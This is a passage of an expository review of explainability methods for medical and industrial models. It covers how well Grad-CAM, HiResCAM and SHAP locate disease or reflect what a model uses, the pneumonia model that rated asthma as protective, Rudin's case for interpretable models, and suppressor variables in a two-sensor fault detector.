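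Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap averaged over the ten findings was 24.0% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower.

For consolidation, where fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than double the radiologists'. This gap is less impressive than it sounds because radiologists often disagree about where a cloudy patch ends. Even their highest overlap for any finding was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

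The heat maps were worst for findings that were small, long or irregularly shaped. On a size scale from 0 for the smallest finding to 1 for the largest, overlap rose by 0.566 across the scale. The likely reason is the heat maps' coarse grid. With fourteen cells across an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels wide, so a small nodule may fit inside one.

Overlap was also higher when the classifier was more confident, and the team suggested that heat maps might be safer to use when confidence is high. The evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.285 across all findings, and part of that comes from the scoring. The team emptied the map when the predicted probability was below a threshold, so a finding the classifier missed scored zero however good its map was. In a separate analysis of hit rate, limited to X-rays that contained the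 finding, higher confidence went with a higher hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

### Breast cancers and three-dimensional scans

A study of mammograms had a similar result. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) trained a network on mammograms from 2,244 women and tested it on mammograms from 748 others. The network detected 69% of the cancers, and 88% of its positive predictions were correct. Three radiologists with access to the pathology reports had worked together to draw boxes around the cancers.

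With a tolerance of 15 pixels, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the radiologists' box in 41% of cases, compared with 30% for Grad-CAM++ and 35% for Eigen-CAM, two related methods. The scores barely changed when Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers that the network had detected (41%, 31% and 36%), so missed cancers don't explain most of the maps' failures. The radiologists drew their boxes by consensus, so nobody knows how often an independent reader would have marked a point inside them.

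Heat maps of three-dimensional scans did even worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

### Four criteria for a trustworthy map

Location is only one of the things a hospital might ask of a heat map. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on four criteria:

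- whether the map locates the disease
- whether it changes when random numbers replace the network's weights
- whether it stays similar when the same type of network is trained again (repeatability)
- whether it stays similar in a different type of network trained on the same data (reproducibility)

The study used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and the other with boxes around pneumonia.

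To test location accuracy, they treated the brightness of each heat-map pixel as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the expert's outline. They scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one blurred shape and used it for every patient.

This average outline, which doesn't depend on the patient or the network, scored 0.142 on pneumothorax and 0.465 on pneumonia. Only XRAI scored significantly higher, with 0.224 and 0.519. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but assigns importance to whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. On pneumonia, the other seven methods scored lower than the average outline.

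Networks trained on the radiologists' outlines scored 0.404 and 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network to locate disease. That is good advice, but the outlines it produces do not explain how a separate network reached its diagnosis.

The next table lists the collections on which each method met each criterion. To meet the criteria in the last two columns, the maps had to score above 0.5 on a structural similarity index that runs from 0 to 1.

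| Method | Locates disease better than the average outline | Responds to random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
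| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

No method met all four criteria on either collection, and the published version of 2021 likewise reports that all eight failed at least one.

Low repeatability doesn't necessarily count against a method, because two equally accurate networks can use different parts of the image, and faithful maps of them should then differ. A method can also be highly repeatable because it mostly follows the shapes in the picture, whatever the network has learned. This may be true of XRAI, which was the best method at locating disease and the most stable between retrained networks, but whose maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned.

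### Randomising the network's weights

The second criterion comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The main test has four steps:

1. Draw the heat map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and draw the map of the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue towards the input until no learned weights remain.
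4. Compare each new map with the first, both by the rank correlation of the pixel scores and by measures of visual similarity.

If the last map still resembles the first, the method is useless for finding out what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed.

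For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, yet the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible. This happened because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies a pixel's brightness by an average gradient. Suppose that randomising the weights leaves every average gradient at either +1 or −1, by chance. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 then scores +0.9 or −0.9, and one with a brightness of 0.1 scores +0.1 or −0.1. The signs are random, but a display that ignores them will still show the bright parts of the photograph, so a viewer will recognise the bird.

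Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still traced the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps from a working model.

The test's results depend on how change is measured. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed in 2018 but passed on Arun and colleagues' X-rays. Plain gradients passed in 2018 but failed on pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps changed at least as much as its maps of two randomly chosen images differ from each other. Chest X-rays look fairly alike, so maps that mostly copy the image will also look alike from patient to patient, which may have made the threshold easy to reach. Even in the 2018 study, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs scored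 about as high on structural similarity as those of the two methods that failed.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises other doubts. It notes that the choice of random weights matters, and suggests that randomising makes the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A gradient map might therefore change because of the added noise, even if it never reflected what the network had learned.

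Making a method pass the sanity checks is not hard. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two methods whose maps kept the outline of the image after randomisation, and the changes remove most of that outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the checks as a necessary condition, which seems right, but a method that passes may still highlight the wrong place.

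### How averaging gradients misplaces the colour

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) explains that Grad-CAM can highlight areas of an image that the model did not use, because it averages the gradients over each feature map.

The small network used earlier to explain Grad-CAM had this problem in the bottom right cell of map 1, where the gradient was zero. Take a second patient, for whom map 1 has a value of 1 in the top left cell and 4 in the bottom right, and map 2 is zero everywhere. The average gradient of map 1 is 1, so Grad-CAM shows the map unchanged, with the bottom right cell brightest. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient (2, 1, 1 or 0):

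$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. With several feature maps, HiResCAM adds up the products:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, it multiplies each cell by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. The gradient of the class score with respect to a cell is therefore that cell's weight, so HiResCAM shows exactly the terms that the network added to get the score, apart from the constant. Draelos and Carin prove this only for the last convolutional layer of such networks. If two or more fully connected layers follow, neither method has a guarantee.

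For many popular networks, the two methods give the same heat map. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map into one number before the final layer, so every cell in a feature map has the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing. If the DenseNet-121 in the CheXlocalize study had this standard design, averaging gradients cannot explain why its heat maps did worse than the radiologists.

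When Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce different maps, Grad-CAM's can look better even though it is less faithful. Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet so that the two methods' maps would differ, trained it on photographs of 20 kinds of object, and compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The mean overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. For 18 of the 20 kinds, people who saw the two maps side by side more often judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the object.

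Grad-CAM seems to have gained this advantage by spreading colour beyond the areas the network used. Draelos and Carin say that nobody should judge whether an explanation is correct by its overlap with an object, because the network may have relied on something else, and an accurate map would then overlap the object little. The same objection applies to comparisons with radiologists' outlines if the aim is to rank methods by how faithfully they show what the network used.

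The spread-out highlighting does not always fall on the right object. In two examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to predict lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Averaging gradients can also wipe out a map. Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, built a network that sorts CT scans by type of sinus disease. Positive and negative gradients cancelled out, so Grad-CAM produced a usable map in only 1 of 30 trial cases, while HiResCAM produced one in all 30.

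### When the map misses the lesion

The Stanford classifier detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map lay on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have used the devices, with the map too coarse to follow a thin tube. It may also have recognised the kind of patient who tends to have a device, for instance from their position in bed, in which case the map was correct to highlight other areas. The Stanford team acknowledged that a low score doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault.

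Arun and colleagues point out that the outline may also leave out something the network could reasonably be expected to use. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, most of which may lie outside the outline of the trapped air. If a classifier relied on the tube, a faithful heat map would score badly. The classifier would also be of little use, because it would identify patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

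An experimenter can tell a bad heat map from a bad model by editing the X-ray in two ways. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumothorax, but the map highlights a shoulder. The first edit replaces the trapped air with normal-looking lung. The second replaces only the shoulder, with one from a healthy patient.

If the first edit lowers the probability to 20% and the second leaves it at 89%, the network relied on the disease and the map was wrong. If the results are reversed, the map correctly showed that the network relied on something other than the disease. If both edits lower the probability, the network uses both places and the map missed one. If neither does, the network may have several sources of evidence, any one of which is enough, and the experimenter will have to edit them together.

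The edits must look realistic, and the experimenter should compare them with edits to random patches of the same size, as in the audit of the COVID-19 classifiers.

Editing a few images does not show how often a fault matters. For the chest tube, a hospital could test the classifier without a heat map by running it separately on pneumothorax patients with and without a tube. If it detects a much smaller share of the cases without one, it probably depends on the tube or on something that tends to accompany it.

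Another approach is to choose a network that the map describes exactly, which removes the doubt about the map. Draelos and Carin argue that low overlap with the radiologists' outlines then counts against the model, and that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. But their proof covers only the small grid in the last convolutional layer. Enlarging that grid to the size of the X-ray treats each cell as if it depended only on the patch of image beneath it. In a deep network, a cell usually depends on a much wider area, so the colour can still be in the wrong place, and checking the map still requires editing the X-ray itself. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that works on patches of the image and is meant to be self-explaining, and compares it with Grad-CAM using the CheXlocalize outlines.

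In 38 of 155 test scans for Dalena and colleagues' sinus network, the brightest point of the HiResCAM map lay outside the patient's body, and the reason is still unknown. The maps may be wrong, because the network has two fully connected layers after its feature maps and the proof for HiResCAM does not cover such networks. The network may also have learned a shortcut. The healthy controls were all patients with an eye disease, the scans came from many providers, and Dalena and colleagues could not find out which scanner made each one. A simple test would be to set everything outside the body to the value of air and run the network again on those 38 scans. If many of the diagnoses changed, the network was using the background.

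## SHAP on operating-theatre monitors, and a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Inputs from an operating-theatre monitor have names, such as pulse or oxygen setting, so a list of their SHAP values can look like a diagnosis, whereas a heat map of a scan leaves the reader to work out what the network found in the coloured region. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe Prescience, a system that produces such lists when predicting hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen. The usual monitors show hypoxaemia only once it has begun.

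The team trained Prescience on the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. The data included minute-by-minute readings from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines, drug doses, laboratory results, written notes, and details such as age and weight. Before surgery, one model estimates whether the patient will have hypoxaemia at any point in the operation. During surgery, a second estimates the risk that blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. Both models add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

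The second model uses 3,905 features, many of which summarise the same signal over different periods. No anaesthetist could read 3,905 scores during an operation, so Lundberg and colleagues calculated one SHAP value for each signal. They represented a missing signal with values from 20 records typical of the whole data set.

The display is a bar with purple segments for factors that raise the risk and green segments for those that lower it. The largest segments have labels. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the normal odds. High body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75, and everything else by 1.2. The factors multiply because Prescience calculates SHAP values on the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers.

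To check the scores, the team replaced one signal at a time with values from other patients and recorded how much the output changed. The squared correlation between these changes and the SHAP values was 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the oxygen setting. This is decent evidence that the output depends on these signals roughly as displayed, but some agreement was to be expected because SHAP fills in missing signals in a similar way.

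### What the test with anaesthetists could show

Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated each patient's risk. They used Prescience for about half of the cases and had only the patient's data for the rest. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with prediction and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
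| During surgery (523 moments) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Nobody received the prediction without the explanation, so the test shows that the two together helped, but not whether the explanation contributed anything. The prediction alone could account for the entire gain, because an anaesthetist who ignored the coloured bar and copied the predicted risk would have matched Prescience's own score, which was higher than the assisted doctors' score on both tasks.

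Lundberg and colleagues also report that when the doctors disagreed with Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them spot Prescience's mistakes, the doctors should have been right more often than wrong. The explanations may still have persuaded sceptical doctors to follow a good prediction, but they could also persuade doctors to follow a bad one.

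Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction requires a third group that sees only the predicted risk. Other researchers have since compared clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions with and without heat maps. In anaesthesia, no prospective trial has compared AI with explanations against AI alone on patients' outcomes, according to Wang, Song and Wang (2026), who reviewed work up to March 2026 in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. *Intraoperative prediction of post-anaesthesia care unit hypotension* describes a later test in which nine anaesthetists each made 192 predictions of low blood pressure after surgery, with and without input from a model. This comparison also measures the value of the model's input as a whole.

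The Prescience test also measured only prediction, since the operations were already over. The University of Washington (2018) nevertheless announced that Prescience could help anaesthetists "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases a year in the United States. The figure assumes that anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of cases and would anticipate 30% with Prescience. Lundberg and colleagues argue that many of these cases may be preventable because drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for 20% of the risk prediction. But that percentage describes what the model uses and does not show how many patients would have done better on a different drug or setting.

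### Why a high score on a setting is not advice to change it

The oxygen setting is a good example, because anaesthetists can change it at any moment. In Prescience, the predicted risk rose when the gas contained less than 40% oxygen, and it also rose at high oxygen levels. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the low-oxygen result may be a warning about routine practice, and that confounding could explain the high-oxygen result. Confounding means that a third factor, here the patient's condition, affects both the setting and the outcome. Anaesthetists turn up the oxygen when a patient is in trouble, so a high setting can be a sign of danger even if the extra oxygen helps.

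Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have failing lungs, and that high oxygen halves everyone's risk of hypoxaemia. Anaesthetists give it mostly to the patients with failing lungs.

| Patients with hypoxaemia | Ordinary oxygen | High oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Failing lungs | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Healthy lungs | 30 of 750 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| All patients | 50 of 800 (6.25%) | 31 of 200 (15.5%) |

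A model that receives only the oxygen setting will correctly predict a 15.5% risk of hypoxaemia for patients on high oxygen. The average risk is 8.1%, so high oxygen gets a SHAP value of +7.4 percentage points, which accurately describes how the setting affects the model's prediction. But if the anaesthetists treated that value as advice and turned the oxygen down for those 200 patients, the number with hypoxaemia would double from 31 to 62.

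Adding the condition of the lungs to the model's inputs would solve the problem in this example, but hospitals don't always record what the anaesthetist knows. When Lundberg and colleagues asked four anaesthetists what they consider before surgery, the combined ranking put lung disease second and asthma fourth. The hospitals' records captured both poorly, and neither was important in the model. Low oxygen settings have the same problem because anaesthetists also choose those to suit the patient, so showing that a routine setting of 30% harms patients would take a trial.

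Lundberg and colleagues point out that Prescience predicts what will happen under usual care, so a patient with a low predicted risk may still need the anaesthetist to step in. They hoped that explanations would let doctors recognise when a prediction reflected their own actions. In the university's announcement, one of the team's anaesthetists went further and looked forward to knowing the "one aspect that's causing the problem". A SHAP value can show that the oxygen setting affected the prediction, but not what would happen to the patient at another setting.

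Recent work often uses similar language. Wang and colleagues found that SHAP is now the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia, and that studies use it to identify "modifiable" targets. One study they review predicted lung complications in 10,284 patients aged 65 or over. Its three leading modifiable factors were the lungs' compliance (how much gas they take in for a given pressure), the driving pressure, and the mechanical power of the ventilator. The anaesthetist only partly controls these factors, although Wang and colleagues describe all three as under direct control. Driving pressure is the volume of each breath divided by the compliance. A 500 ml breath needs a pressure of 10 units if the lungs take in 50 ml per unit, but 20 units if they are stiffer and take in only 25 ml. A sicker patient with stiffer lungs therefore has a higher driving pressure at the same ventilator settings.

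Models for heart surgery have the same problem. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review, found that researchers now routinely report SHAP values for these models, and that blood transfusion and urine output have been among the main contributors to predicted death and kidney injury. But surgeons transfuse patients who are bleeding, and low urine output can be a result of kidney failure. Both reviews warn that SHAP values do not establish causes, and Wang and colleagues add that much of the literature doesn't emphasise this enough.

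### The model that rated asthma as protective

Confounding by treatment had already nearly endangered pneumonia patients in the mid-1990s. Researchers were trying to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, which learned rules that people could read, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

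In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors thought the asthma rule was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had sent them home because the model predicted a low risk, they would have lost the care that was keeping their risk low.

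The team decided not to use the neural network. It had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers knew how to correct that, but they could not find out what else it had learned. They instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a single weight. It had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but they could change that weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has the form

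$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where *p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid that does the same for a pair of inputs. The model has 46 curves and 10 grids. A doctor can look up a patient's score on each of them, add the scores to the constant, and arrive at the prediction. The AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

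This model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Its graphs showed exactly how asthma affected the prediction, because the graphs make up the model, but they did not show the cause of the pattern. Intensive care was not among the 46 inputs, and doctors still had to explain the pattern.

SHAP would have added nothing for an input that appears only in its own curve. The SHAP value of such an input is the height of the curve minus the curve's average over the background records. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so with those patients as the background, the SHAP value equals the height of the curve.

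The graphs revealed patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients with no blood urea result had a lower predicted risk as well, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy.

An expert who recognises such a pattern can flatten the curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem. This is probably because a model trained without it could learn much the same pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing. Whether to correct the pattern depends on what the model is for. A hospital deciding whom to admit should correct it, but an insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under existing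 care should leave it alone.

### Describing data and explaining disease

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, give a general explanation for this. They use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between using a model to describe patterns in data, to predict outcomes, and to explain what causes those outcomes. A model trained to predict learns whatever patterns improve its predictions, so an explanation of how it works also describes its training data. They conclude that methods such as SHAP describe models and do not identify the biological mechanisms behind a disease.

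They demonstrated this with simulated patients, for whom they had written the causal rules themselves. A boosted-tree model trained on 20,000 of these patients predicted kidney disease with an AUC of 0.80, and its probabilities were well calibrated. Its SHAP values were a poor guide to causes for three of the four inputs:

- Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it had the least importance of the four. The model already had information about high blood pressure, so smoking added little.
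- Old age raised the risk of kidney disease, but the model gave older patients lower predictions. All the patients were in hospital, where old people may be for many other reasons, so kidney disease was more common among the younger patients there.
- Insulin had no effect on kidney disease, but it had the greatest importance. It stood in for diabetes, which did cause the disease and which was missing from the data.

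A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin because of its score would harm the patient without helping the kidneys. In other data, an input with no link to the outcome can even get a high score because it cancels noise in another input.

Carriero and colleagues extend their conclusion to models that are transparent by design. The assumptions needed to interpret a number as a causal effect usually hold for at most one input, such as a treatment the researchers set out to study. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that some of their own graphs would change shape if they added or removed other inputs and retrained the model.

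Carriero and colleagues also think that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model is sensible, because an accurate model may rely on strange patterns. The age pattern, for example, would remain useful in similar hospitals. In the asthma case, the team did discover a real danger through a strange pattern, but both patterns were true of the data, and what mattered was how each had arisen and what the hospital would do with the prediction. Someone who questions only surprising patterns will miss unsurprising ones that can mislead. Few readers would be surprised that patients on insulin have more kidney disease, and some might wrongly conclude that insulin causes it.

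### Rudin's argument and the best reply

Lundberg and colleagues presented SHAP as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the two often don't conflict, and that explaining a black box is a poor substitute for using a model people can understand. Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to a person or consistent with knowledge of the field. Short lists of rules, points-based scores and Caruana's curves all qualify.

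Rudin argues that complex models are seldom much more accurate than simple ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results led to significant improvements because it helped the team find errors in the data. The pneumonia results also fit Rudin's claim about accuracy.

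Rudin's other main argument is that no explanation can match a black box perfectly, because one that did would be the same model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%. This argument is strong against methods like LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one, but weaker against SHAP, because an exactly calculated SHAP value is a true statement about the model for a given baseline. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is a stronger objection to SHAP. For example, two models that worked differently could both produce the engine monitor's scores of 9 and 5.

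Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

One objection is that monitor data may need complex models. For predictions during surgery, with 8 million training examples, Prescience's boosted trees clearly beat a linear model. For predictions before surgery, with 42,000 examples and no monitor signals, the trees were only slightly better. This only weakly supports the objection, because Lundberg and colleagues did not test a model like Caruana's, which can also fit curves and interactions between pairs of inputs.

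Interpretable models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. A doctor who sees only those six terms has something much like a list of SHAP values. Carriero and colleagues call the division into "glass box" and "black box" models a false dichotomy, partly because even a decision tree can become too complicated to understand.

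The best reply to Rudin is that patients need evidence of benefit more than they need a readable model. Wang and colleagues cite the Bispectral Index, which converts brain signals into a score for the depth of anaesthesia by an undisclosed method. They attribute anaesthetists' trust in it to randomised trials. They also acknowledge that doctors had to learn from experience about its failures, such as the misleadingly high scores that ketamine can produce. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

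The asthma case shows why the type of test matters. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as protective predicted their survival well. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed it, but only by sending people with asthma home. Because the rule was readable, people could find the problem before anyone was at risk, which strongly supports Rudin's argument.

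It was enough only because the doctors knew how hospitals treated asthma. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) describes a demanding standard from earlier work on expert systems, which requires a justification to draw on knowledge of causes in the field. Unlike the rule itself, the doctors' account of it met this standard. Correcting the curve does not remove the need for a trial, because the expert who redraws it has to estimate how often people with asthma would die without prompt, intensive treatment, and the data contain few such patients.

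## A fault detector with two sensors: attribution to a signal unrelated to the fault

People can misread even a model that fits on one line. Suppose a factory bolts a vibration sensor to the housing of a bearing. The sensor picks up the signal of a developing fault, *z*, along with the vibration of the factory floor, *d*. A second sensor, on the floor nearby, picks up only *d*:

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

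Let *z* and *d* be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so each value is a deviation from the usual level. Subtracting the floor reading from the bearing reading removes the floor vibration, so the best fault detector is $f=x_1-x_2$, which recovers *z* exactly.

Floor vibration does not cause the fault, and the floor reading alone gives no information about the bearing, but the detector can't recover the fault exactly without it. From the bearing sensor alone, the best estimate of the fault is half the reading, because fault and floor vibration contribute equally to it on average, and the mean squared error is 0.5 instead of 0. Statisticians call an input like the floor reading a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. This differs from confounding by treatment, where the input and the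 outcome are associated in the data.

### One prediction, two sets of SHAP values

Suppose the fault signal is 2 and the floor vibration is 3. The sensors read 5 and 3, and the detector outputs 2. The average output is 0, so SHAP divides the full 2 between the sensors. Their scores depend on which value replaces a missing reading.

Interventional Shapley values are computed by drawing the missing reading from all the records, whatever the known reading is. Both readings average 0, so the output averages 5 − 0 = 5 when only the bearing reading is known and 0 − 3 = −3 when only the floor reading is known.

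Conditional Shapley values use only records that match the known reading. When the bearing sensor reads 5, the floor sensor reads 2.5 on average, so the output averages 2.5. When the floor sensor reads 3, the bearing sensor also averages 3, so the output averages 0.

| Readings known | Average output, independent draws | Average output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Bearing only | 5 | 2.5 |
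| Floor only | −3 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the scores with independent draws are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(5-0)+(2-(-3))\bigr]=5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(-3-0)+(2-5)\bigr]=-3$$

and with conditional draws they are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(2.5-0)+(2-0)\bigr]=2.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(2-2.5)\bigr]=-0.25$$

Both pairs add up to 2. Neither gives the floor sensor zero.

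### Why the floor sensor's score is correct

The −3 correctly describes how the floor reading affects the detector's output. If an engineer holds the bearing reading at 5 and replaces the floor reading with its average, 0, the output rises from 2 to 5. A broken cable could have the same effect. A floor sensor that wrongly read 5 would be worse, because the output would fall to 0 and hide the fault. A score of zero for the floor sensor would be dangerous, because anyone deciding which sensors to inspect needs to know that the output depends on it.

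Suppose the cables are fine and a forklift drives past, raising the floor vibration from 3 to 4. Both readings rise by 1, and the output stays at 2. The output doesn't depend on how much the floor shakes, even though it depends on the floor sensor's reading. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss an equivalent example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and conclude that it is unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

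The score of −3 describes the detector's formula. It doesn't show that a shaking floor is evidence against a fault. In another factory, an overflow alarm might subtract the flow out of a tank from the flow in, with the two flows varying independently. If inflow is 5 above average and outflow is 3 above average, the interventional scores are again +5 and −3, but here a high outflow does make an overflow less likely. The formula and the scores are the same in both factories, so an engineer needs to know how the readings arise to tell a suppressor, like the floor vibration, from a protective factor, like the outflow.

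### Suppressors and the tests that reward them

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings. In its example, one channel contains a brain signal plus interference such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the interference. The best classifier subtracts one channel from the other, giving both equally strong weights. We can conclude from these weights only that at least one channel contains the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

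Looking only at the largest weights does not help. In a second example from the same paper, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the class and the informative channel has 0.83, but using both raises the correlation to 0.92.

To correct this for linear models, the paper uses the covariance of each input with the model's output. Together, these covariances are called the activation pattern. For the fault detector, the pattern is 1 for the bearing sensor and 0 for the floor sensor. It shows where the fault signal appears, but not which sensors the detector needs.

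*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that, with two inputs of this kind, plain gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a score. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision. For the fault detector, the smallest change that brings the output to zero is to lower the bearing reading from 5 to 4 and raise the floor reading from 3 to 4, even though making the floor vibrate more would not repair the bearing.

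The methods that gave the suppressor zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One plots the model's average output at each value of an input. For the floor sensor the plot is flat, because the fault is 0 on average however much the floor shakes. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their example is linear and that real suppressors may carry a little information about the target. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present.

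Deletion tests cannot expose the misreading, because deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse. Setting the floor reading to zero raises the detector's mean squared error from 0 to 1, the same error as always reporting no fault. Shuffling the floor readings between records raises it to 2. Even a detector retrained on the bearing sensor alone has an error of 0.5. An attribution that ranks the floor sensor highly will therefore look faithful to the detector, and it is faithful in that sense.

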